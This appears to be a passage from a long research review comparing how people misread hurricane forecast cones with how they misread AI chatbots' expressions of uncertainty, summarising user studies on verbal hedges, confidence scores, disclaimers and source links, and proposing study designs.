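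These risks are inferred from the storm-track experiments. The image-labeling study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not test whether people anchor on one answer in a set.

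## How people read verbal hedges from AI systems

Most chatbot answers don't show confidence with a percentage, shaded words or a set of alternatives. Users have to judge the system's confidence from its wording, and people interpret the same words differently.

### How likely is "likely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its uncertainty words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Readers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentences gave the numerical range beside the word.

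Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% expects such statements to be wrong three times in ten, but the IPCC uses the phrase for statements it expects to be wrong at most once in ten.

Hurricane forecasters have no such scale for their confidence in a storm's predicted strength. Eicher and colleagues note that the Hurricane Center's specialists can express it only loosely, with phrases such as "there is some chance". One resident might reasonably take that to mean 5% and another 40%.

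A 2022 review by Ripberger and colleagues, which Eicher and colleagues cite, found strong evidence that adding numbers to terms such as "unlikely" helps. In one of Eicher and colleagues' surveys, nearly 90% of respondents preferred forecasts with at least some percentages. But people who want percentages may still misunderstand them, as the readings of "30% chance of rain" show. A 2011 study by Durbach and Stewart found that full probability distributions overloaded people and led to poor decisions, while simpler summaries worked better.

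Readers' own opinions may also affect how they interpret a hedge. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tried to avoid this by using statements that readers could not judge for themselves, such as claims about an acquaintance's belongings. But chatbot users often ask about things they already have opinions about.

Small changes in the wording of an AI answer can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced with different phrases.

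| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is far too large for that. "I'm not sure" almost stopped people from relying on the answer, and it was also the most common hedge that chat models produced in the same study.

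### Hedges in front of longer answers

Hedges have much weaker effects when a full explanation follows. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web.

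One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and another saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". In both groups, the researchers randomly chose half of the answers to have a hedge, so a hedge gave no clue whether the answer was right.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the AI's answers | 58% | 74% |
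| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and were significantly more accurate than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. These results don't establish that first-person wording works better, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy.

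Comparing answers within each group, however, shows a larger effect for impersonal hedges. They reduced agreement with the answers they introduced from 85% to 71%, while first-person hedges reduced it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them warier of one answer.

Participants' explanations fit this interpretation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system than those who saw no hedges (2.91 versus 3.25 out of 5).

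### What models know and what users think they know

A model's token probabilities can contain useful information about its accuracy that never reaches the user. To measure how much is lost, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that AI answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which are now old models.

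When the researchers compared right answers with wrong ones, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the answers. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, so they understood the order of the phrases. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare nine-word statement.

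The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is not a meaningful difference. A chatbot that says it is somewhat sure and then gives 100 words of reasoning may therefore partly undo its hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This evidence is promising but indirect, because nobody used a system that chose its hedges this way.

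Matched hedges also didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across those experiments, people who overruled the AI were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Participants were supposed to rely only on what they knew and what the AI told them, so a hedge gave them a reason to doubt an answer but no help in finding a better one.

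### Do hedges help people tell right from wrong?

Some evidence suggests that signs of low confidence lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. In the experiment with 5,151 people, Augenstein compared high- and low-confidence versions of labels, percentages and wording. Low confidence reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the reduction did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

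A hedge that makes people reject both kinds of answer can still be useful if enough of the answers are wrong. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of right answers by *r* percentage points and of wrong answers by *w* points. Then:

change in good decisions = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *r*

The table applies this to Kim and colleagues' results. The last column is based on the assumption that people would react the same way to an AI system that was right 90% of the time.

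| Hedge | Fall in acceptance of right answers | Fall in acceptance of wrong answers | Change in good decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | +2.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Impersonal | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | +1.8 points | −9.0 points |

By this estimate, randomly placed first-person hedges help only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they show why a result from a system that was wrong half the time may not apply to a more accurate one.

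A real system would not hedge at random, and a good one would hedge mostly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this matters, using recorded sessions in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI system, which then chose and placed them. The person could not see the AI's board, and a description like "the pink piece" might fit several pieces.

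The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who decided whether to accept the AI's latest move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Participants saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
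| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves worked about as well as letting people see the board. But the researchers could place them this way only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful. Of the 42 messages with such a hedge, 29 (69%) described wrong moves. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so the hedge gave almost no information about which ones to reject. Poelitz and colleagues say such hedges can do more harm than good. Results were worse with these hedges than with descriptions alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

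The precise description was itself valuable because people could compare the piece with what they had asked for. Hedges can help similarly if they prompt people to check. In the medical experiment, people reported searching the web for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. A hedge can improve decisions even if it isn't well targeted, but only if the user has something to check the answer against and time to check it.

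### Hearing a hedge as tact or bad news

People use hedges for reasons other than doubt. A doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news, and a patient who recognizes the tact may conclude that the bad news is probably true.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to interpret a doctor's statement that a patient would "possibly" develop a condition. People thought the word conveyed a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. They were also more likely to think the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and those who interpreted the word as tact gave higher probabilities.

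This resembles the size misreading because the listener mixes up how likely the news is with how serious it is.

Researchers have only partly tested whether people interpret a chatbot's hedges as tact. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why the AI system expressed uncertainty, 102 said that it had trouble answering the question. A few gave social or legal reasons. One thought the system wanted "to appear more human", and others thought it was protecting its credibility, avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice.

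A person who thinks a hedge is there to limit liability may make the opposite mistake from the patient who takes it as tact. If every medical answer seems to carry a legal caveat, the user learns nothing from it about a particular answer and may ignore a warning that reflects real doubt. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not compare the decisions of people who gave different explanations. They also did not vary the severity of the news, so the idea that a chatbot's "possibly" sounds more probable when the news is worse is only an inference from research on doctors.

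### Sentences without a hedge

If a chatbot hedges one sentence, readers may take the unhedged sentences around it as certain. This would be a boundary misreading, like assuming that unhighlighted text has already been checked.

Some users reason this way about whole answers. One participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." If this reasoning were common, people who saw hedges on some answers should have accepted more of the wrong answers that had no hedge than people who saw no hedges.

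Seeing hedges on some answers did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers that had none. People who saw no hedges at all accepted 67% of the wrong answers. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the impersonal-hedge group also accepted it 67% of the time, and people in the first-person group accepted it 56% of the time. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate, but it shows no sign of a boundary misreading. The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful even with answers that had no hedge.

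The puzzle experiment gave mixed results. When the researchers hedged only wrong moves, they left some wrong moves unhedged, and people accepted 37% of those. People who saw no hedges in the experiment accepted 51% of the same messages. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves left unhedged, compared with 56% among people who saw no hedges, a difference that could easily be chance. In both cases, the unhedged messages sounded less confident to people who saw hedges on other messages than to people who saw none, whereas a boundary misreading would make them sound more confident.

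Two experiments have partly tested the parallel on AI text, and the evidence so far is mostly against it. But both applied hedges to whole answers or messages. Neither tested a single hedged sentence in an otherwise confident paragraph, where the contrast is easier to notice and the reader may assume the chatbot considered each sentence separately.

### Hedges that come last

A hedge may also come too late, like the mention of a clot at the end of the answer about a sore calf. Readers who miss it, or who have already decided by then, would be making the same mistake as people who focus on the forecast cone's center line and overlook the uncertainty around it.

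The strongest evidence that hedges work comes from answers that began with a hedge, where readers could hardly miss it. Kim and colleagues replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with the hedge, and Steyvers and colleagues told the models to express their uncertainty at the start.

Augenstein included a version that put the doubt at the end. For example, after giving snake plant care instructions, the chatbot added that not many sources listed the same instructions and that the user should double-check. Low confidence had a small effect in this version, as it did with labels and percentages, and the formats did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people skipped doubt at the end more than they skipped a label.

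The study also wasn't designed to test whether readers skip a hedge that follows a firm conclusion, because no group saw the same doubt at the beginning. Participants had to keep the conversation on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions about it, which is more attention than many real answers get. A late hedge could even have an advantage because it is the last thing the reader sees. The claim that readers skip late hedges is therefore only an inference from the hurricane evidence.

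### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written guidance mostly treats hedging as a matter of honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organized around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also removed much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

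The first draft of the Spec, in May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better. The ranking doesn't include the size of either effect, so it can't be used to determine how uncertain a model should be before it hedges.

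Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Under it, Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey no more or less confidence than it has. It should also avoid unnecessary caveats and deliberate vagueness, and it may be diplomatic but not at the expense of honesty. If Claude follows this guidance, its hedges should express doubt rather than tact. Users may still read them as tact because they bring expectations from conversations with people.

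Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, builds on the experiment by Kim and colleagues and suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that" and "I'm not sure, but it seems". It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with users.

Models don't necessarily follow such advice unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, fewer than 1% of the responses contained a general hedge. When given images of the board, the models asked for clarification after only 3.5 to 16.7% of instructions. They were especially poor at recognizing uncertainty when several pieces looked alike. Adding such pieces greatly increased their errors but hardly changed the uncertainty they reported, because they tended to choose one wrong piece almost as confidently as they chose the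 right one.

### One answer in three wordings

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a thin vertical crack in a basement wall. The system estimates an 80% chance that the concrete shrank harmlessly as it dried, a 15% chance that wet soil is pressing on the wall, and a 5% chance that the foundation is moving. These figures and the three replies below are invented.

| Reply | Misreading it risks |
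|---|---|
| "It's possible that your foundation is moving. You might want to ask a structural engineer to take a look." | **Size misreading.** The homeowner may hear "possible" as a gentle way of giving bad news and think the foundation is probably moving. |
| "The crack formed when the concrete dried. I'm not sure, but it may let in some water after heavy rain. It won't get any wider, so you can seal it yourself." | **Boundary misreading.** The hedge about water makes the other claims sound settled, although there is a 20% chance that the first one is wrong. |
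| "The crack formed when the concrete dried, and it's harmless. Brush out the dust, fill the crack with epoxy and leave it to harden before you paint. That said, other causes are possible." | **Centerline misreading.** The homeowner may start on the repair and give no thought to the other causes. |

The first reply would be clearer with a number, such as "there's about a 5% chance that your foundation is moving". The second needs a hedge on the cause of the crack, because the advice to seal it depends on the cause. The final sentence of the third doesn't name another possible cause or suggest what to do about it, so even a homeowner who reads it carefully won't know to call an engineer if the crack gets wider.

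## Whether explanations and redesigns correct the misreadings

All three replies about the basement wall are easy to reword, but clearer wording doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it or act on it. Hurricane researchers have tried to correct misreadings of the cone by explaining it and by redrawing it, with mixed results. Researchers have run fewer tests of similar remedies for AI displays.

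### Explaining what the cone means

In two experiments published in 2018, Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty gave participants instructions for reading hurricane forecasts, either with or without an explanation of the cone's graphical conventions. They measured whether participants agreed with common misconceptions and how much damage participants predicted at different places and times.

The explanation reduced the misconceptions people stated. It lowered their damage predictions in only one of the two experiments.

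Lower damage predictions also don't clearly show that an explanation worked. People who stop thinking that the cone shows a growing storm should predict less damage at later times, but those who stop thinking that places outside the cone are safe should predict more damage there. An overall fall in predicted damage could mean that the explanation corrected the size misreading, or just that it made the storm seem less threatening.

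Boone and colleagues also found individual differences that did not show up in the averages. In an invented example of how this can happen, four people use a scale from 1 (none) to 9 (severe) to rate the damage they expect at five distances from the centerline. Each expects no damage beyond a sharp cutoff.

| Distance | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
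| 10 miles | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 miles | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 50 miles | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 70 miles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 90 miles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four people are making a boundary misreading, but their average falls steadily, as it would if they understood that risk declines gradually. An explanation could also help only one of them and barely change the average. Boone and colleagues recommended paying more attention to what each person already knows and believes about hurricanes and the graphic.

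### Knowing what a display means and using it

A person can describe a display correctly and still misuse it. A student who has just read that the cone doesn't show the storm's size will probably reject a statement that it does. But when the same student has to rate the damage at the wide end of the cone, the picture may influence the rating more than the instructions do.

Others may use a display sensibly without being able to explain it, as Wu and colleagues' experiments suggested.

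*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 601 people in total, that compared judgments about a visualization with decisions based on it. Earlier research had found decisions less accurate than judgments, but in these experiments they tended to be more accurate, though the effects were not large. Oral and colleagues concluded that researchers can't safely use judgments as a substitute for decisions. A quiz about what a confidence percentage means could therefore overstate or understate how well users apply it.

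### Redrawing the cone

A team at the University of Miami designed two alternatives to the cone and tested them on 43 university students. Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, compared three maps:

- the standard cone, with slightly stronger contrast
- a cone with blurred edges and even gray shading, with a note above it on how to read it
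- a cone with three shades of gray, for a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's center, with separate maps for watches and warnings and a longer note

The blurred edges were meant to prevent the boundary misreading. For nine real storms, students divided 100 points among eight directions to show where they thought the center would go. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced meteorologists and added up the differences.

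Halving that total gives the number of points, out of 100, that a student placed differently from the experts. This was about 21 for the standard cone, 23 for the evenly shaded one and 22 for the one with three shades. Neither redesign improved on the standard cone, and the evenly shaded one did significantly worse, though only by about two points. Students said its gray was too light to see easily, so the shade, rather than the blurred edge, may have caused the worse result.

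The researchers also tracked where students looked. The map with three shades had the longest note, but students spent less time looking at that note than at the shorter text at the top of the other two maps, probably because the note was partway down the page.

Some students thought the soft edge made the warning less urgent, while a few said the gradual shading eliminated "a false sense of security". The standard cone was the first choice of 19 students, and all five who explained what they thought it meant were wrong.

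The task may have missed some benefits of the new designs, because students only had to say where the center would go. Their answers couldn't show whether they still took the cone for the storm's size or thought places outside it would escape the wind. Wu and colleagues had used a similar task and found little difference between a track and a cone, so this kind of task may not be sensitive to changes in design.

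Millet, Cairo and colleagues (2020) also reported mixed results in *Beautiful Visualizations Slain by Ugly Facts* for two redesigns they had expected to be easier to understand. According to MIT Technology Review, Alberto Cairo, a member of both teams, thought clearer labels and legends would fix some misreadings but expected others to be harder to correct because people tend to take graphics literally.

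### Icons that fade in and out

Liu and colleagues (2017) made larger changes to the display. They showed Hurricane Center meteorologists a map with icons at a sample of the storm's possible positions. The meteorologists worried that viewers would pay too much attention to particular icons, as the students in the oil-rig experiments did with particular tracks. The team therefore made the icons fade in and out, so none stayed on screen for long.

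They tested this version and three others on 133 people at two universities. Each person saw one type of display, which showed where the storm might be in 48 hours. In each of 40 trials, participants rated the damage to an oil rig on a scale from 1 to 9. They then marked statements true or false. The table shows the share who agreed with each of three of these statements.

| The forecast shows | Single region (66% chance) | Three nested bands | Fading icons for strength | Fading circles for size |
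|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the hurricane | 58% | 41% | 38% | 59% (correct) |
| The intensity of the hurricane | 9% | 44% | 97% (correct) | 71% |
| The passing of time | 0% | 6% | 41% | 41% |

Fewer people made the size misreading with the icons than with the single region, but the difference of 20 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% interval roughly −5 to 44, with about 30 people in each group). The icons may well reduce the misreading, but more than a third of the people who saw them still made it.

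The animation introduced a new error. Every display showed a single moment, yet 41% of those who saw moving icons or circles thought that time was passing. Many viewers of the nested bands seem to have mistaken a higher chance of the storm's center for a stronger storm.

The icons did make expected damage fall more gradually with distance, by 0.12 points for every 10 kilometers compared with 0.21 for the single region. But ratings at the center of the forecast were also 2.5 points lower with the icons. By the model's estimates, people who saw icons expected less damage than those who saw the single region at any distance up to about 270 kilometers. The icons also showed how strong the storm might be, so the lower ratings may have been reasonable. One of the moving-track experiments by Witt, Clegg and their colleagues had a similar trade-off.

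*Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward* concludes that every available display of a hurricane's path causes some misunderstanding. A designer therefore has to consider how much harm each misreading would do, as well as how many people make it.

### Adding inland alerts

The Hurricane Center tested the cone with inland watches and warnings in 2024 and 2025 before making it the standard graphic this year (Weatherboy, 2026). Elizabeth Ray and colleagues at Florida State University compared it with the older version, using maps of Hurricane Ian from the day before landfall. The new version made watch areas easier to find but did not change how much risk people perceived or what they intended to do.

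The graphic may have worked even though intentions didn't change. Someone outside the newly colored areas has no reason to feel more at risk, and someone who already planned to leave can't become much more willing to go. A useful test would measure whether people inside the inland alert areas became more concerned.

Both maps carried a banner saying that hazardous conditions can occur outside the cone. The Florida students in Witt and colleagues' experiment relied on the cone's edge despite a similar statement. Ray said that the belief that a wider cone means a bigger storm "can be hard to shake", even with an updated graphic.

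### Notices that AI can make mistakes

The nearest equivalent to that banner is the small notice under many chatbot answers saying that AI can make mistakes. Like the banner, it is true and always the same, so it can't help users decide which answers to doubt.

By the same calculation as for hedges, a notice that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally does harm if the system is right more than half the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, a five-point drop in acceptance would reduce good decisions by four points. A notice helps users of such a system only if it leads them to check answers, or if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers much more than of right ones.

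In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Augenstein and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. A permanent notice may therefore remind people that answers need checking, which they already know, without helping them decide when to check.

The research team's later experiment did not include a general notice, but every medical answer ended by advising the user to consult a health professional. Participants rated medical answers slightly less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics (3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.73 and 3.75). The advice may have lowered the ratings, but people may also be warier of any medical answer. The idea that users ignore AI notices is only an inference from the fact that some people ignore the cone's banner.

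### Notes on what a percentage means

Since people understand "85% confident" in several ways, Augenstein and colleagues propose telling them what the number represents or how the system calculated it. A useful note might read: "In our tests, about 85 of every 100 answers with this score were right. Nobody has checked this one." The first sentence tells users what the 85% is a percentage of, and the second corrects the belief that a high score means the system has verified the answer. A developer could truthfully write the first sentence only after testing the system on questions similar to the user's.

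The experiment did not test such a note. One version had a "Learn more" link beside the confidence label, but participants saw only a screenshot and could not open it.

Judging from studies of weather displays, an explanatory note would probably improve what users say about the percentage, as Boone and colleagues' explanation did for the cone. Its effect on what users do is less certain. The note's position would matter, because the students in Miami spent little time on a note placed partway down the page. Even a prominent key may not be enough, since many people in the temperature study misread the range despite having one.

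### An experiment with six AI displays

In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when an AI system is unsure about health advice, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions. But asking the system about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

In June 2025, Augenstein and colleagues tested how much confidence displays affect people's opinions of an answer. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six displays:

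| Display | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence in small text below the answer |
| Confidence bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source label | Icons for the answer's sources |
| Sources and wording | The icons, with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt |

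The choice of display made little difference. It explained about 0.2% of the variation in perceived accuracy, and no two displays differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People trusted the chatbot most when they saw a confidence label and least when they saw a percentage, although most of the earlier interviewees had preferred percentages. The difference in trust between these two groups was 0.13 standard deviations. If one person were chosen at random from each, the person who saw the label would report more trust about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

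Comparing displays in this way can hide the effect of the confidence information, because half of the people in each confidence group saw high confidence and half saw low, so the two effects could cancel out. The direct comparison between high and low confidence avoids this problem, but the difference was small there too. On average, participants rated even low-confidence answers above the middle of the accuracy scale, although a figure of 30%, taken literally, means the answer is more likely wrong than right.

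After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust or on people's overall impression of the chatbot. Trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer would report more trust than one who saw a wrong answer about 91% of the time.

Unsurprisingly, a confidence score matters less once people know the answer. It could still affect their trust in the chatbot's future answers, because a system that gave its wrong answer a low score deserves more trust than one that gave it a high score. Trust did fall more, on average, among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points, compared with 0.41). But they also tended to start with more trust, so part of the larger fall may only have brought them down to everyone else's level.

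The main limitation is that each person saw only one answer, so the experiment measured first impressions. Users of a real chatbot can learn over weeks whether its "85%" answers are usually right, and they may then pay more attention to the score or stop looking at it. The experiment also did not record whether people would water the plant or take the drug as instructed.

### Source links and interactive displays

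Unlike a confidence score, a link to a source gives users something to check. In the experiment, people who saw sources with a sentence about confidence were the most satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer. Their satisfaction was only 0.14 standard deviations higher than that of people who saw the confidence bubble.

Links to sources may increase trust without improving accuracy if nobody opens them. Augenstein and colleagues cite another study by Kim and colleagues, in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on the AI system, but did not eliminate overreliance. Some interviewees said they wouldn't check links when they were in a hurry.

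In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried giving users more help in deciding what to do about uncertainty. They first watched 12 people read long AI answers and mark the parts that seemed uncertain. Readers often couldn't decide how much text to mark. Some were suspicious of very specific details, and others of vague passages.

The team then built a display that lists the parts of an answer most worth checking, in order of priority, with the reason for doubt and possible responses. In a test with 18 people who had limited capacity for checking, the display led to more efficient checking than ordinary confidence cues did, and people found the work less demanding. The study compared the whole system with a simpler one, so it is unclear whether the ordering, the reasons or the suggested responses made the difference. The results are promising, but the sample was small, and someone with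 a quick question may not want to work through such a list.

In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, neither shaded words nor scores for reasoning steps made people more accurate.

### Showing uncertainty or giving advice

If people misread displays of uncertainty even after an explanation, designers could leave the uncertainty out and tell people what to do. Data journalists often leave it out. Garro, Wisbar and colleagues reviewed about 900 news articles for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) and found 75 graphics that showed uncertainty visually. They also held a workshop with 11 data journalists, who worried that readers would misinterpret such graphics and that the story would lose its clear message.

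Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, point out that people who see a forecast without any uncertainty tend to supply their own, which may have little to do with the evidence. Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2012 that forecasts with uncertainty information improved weather-related decisions and reduced the effects of forecast error. In the survey of Floridians by Eicher and colleagues, the new hurricane graphics differed little from the standard cone on most measures, but according to Embry-Riddle, one of the best combined the cone with a short chart showing the percentage chance of landfall at several places.

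Uncertainty information can also change decisions without improving them. Fygenson and colleagues had 923 people across three experiments act as operators of an electrical grid. Participants saw a wind forecast with a range around it and decided whether to cut the power, because winds above 50 mph could start a wildfire. They earned 5 cents for a correct choice, paid 2 cents to cut the power, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind passed 50 mph. If *p* is the chance that it does, the two choices are equally good when

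0.05*p* − 0.02 = 0.05(1 − *p*) − 0.10*p*

which gives *p* = 35%. Above that, cutting the power pays better on average.

Some forecasts also stated how confident the forecasters were, and this changed people's decisions. But the researchers had set the outcomes to match the wind forecast, so the stated confidence didn't help people earn more. In earlier studies of the same task, people were more cautious when they saw a 95% range than a 50% range. They may have just checked whether the range crossed the 50 mph line, much as some people check whether their town is inside the cone.

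Advice avoids this problem because it tells people what to do. Ray recommends pairing the cone with clear local information about likely impacts and what action to take. Practitioners interviewed for *Role of Graphics in Disaster Communication* (2026) also used graphics to guide immediate action, for example by showing where the exits are.

Advice also need not replace the details. *The Worst Weather In America* (2026) tested simple icons that summarized the hazards in forecasts of extreme cold. The icons drew more attention to the risks of outdoor activities and did not consistently reduce people's use of the detailed forecast. Participants were paid for their attention, though, and hikers in a hurry might read only the icons. The paper also warns that a forecast reduced to "too dangerous to visit" would be useless to a rescue team that has to go anyway.

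The rescue team needs the details because its costs and goals are different from a hiker's. The same is true of people who ask a chatbot for help. Suppose a chatbot estimates a 20% chance that a traveler will miss a connection, and an earlier train costs $40 more. Taking the earlier train is worthwhile if

chance of missing the connection × cost of missing it > $40

A tourist who would lose $100 by arriving late should keep the original train, because the expected loss is only $20. A job candidate who would lose $1,000 should take an earlier train. If the chatbot doesn't know which traveler is asking, any single recommendation will be wrong for one of them. If it gives only the percentage, each traveler has to decide what to do, and either may misread the number.

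A chatbot could combine a probability with advice: "There's about a 20% chance you'll miss the connection. Take the earlier train if being late would cost you more than $200." This answer makes clear which event the probability refers to and how each traveler should choose. Mei and colleagues partly tested this approach on AI answers with a display that paired reasons for doubt with possible responses. The idea that a single sentence of advice would work as well is an inference from the hurricane and weather research.

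## How user studies could detect the same errors in AI displays

Researchers could adapt the cone experiments into a single study of AI confidence displays, with one test for each misreading. The three tests proposed here use invented scenarios and payments and have no results yet.

### Why averages can miss a misreading

According to *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), studies of uncertainty displays mostly measure how accurately people read values off a display, or how satisfied and confident they say they are. Neither measure shows what people think the display means.

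A study that asks users only about trust can miss changes in their behavior. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants' average confidence in the AI's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four groups. Neither this confidence nor their opinions of the system afterwards differed significantly between groups. Yet shaded words raised agreement with the AI, and scores for reasoning steps reduced clicks on links.

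Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people answer visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of that answer. Accuracy was 37% alone, 50% with the AI's answer, and 49% with the explanation. Average confidence barely changed when the AI's answer appeared, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

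Agreement rates have a different weakness, because opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose people accept 80% of the 20 claims in an AI report with no highlighting. The system then highlights three claims, and people accept 29% of those and 89% of the rest. They still accept 80% of the claims on average, although they now trust the unmarked text more than before.

Differences between people can also cancel out. When people see "85%" on a set of 20 instructions, some may look for three mistakes while others assume that the system has verified everything, so average trust might not change.

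### What participants need to know

Researchers can call a choice a mistake only if the participant had enough information to find a better one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to justify that conclusion.

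The same paper gives the example of an imaginary study in which participants decide whether to book flights that may be delayed, and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. They see an AI system's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction", but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure is a probability of. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't work out the best choice, so if participants often followed wrong predictions, that wouldn't prove that people rely on AI too much.

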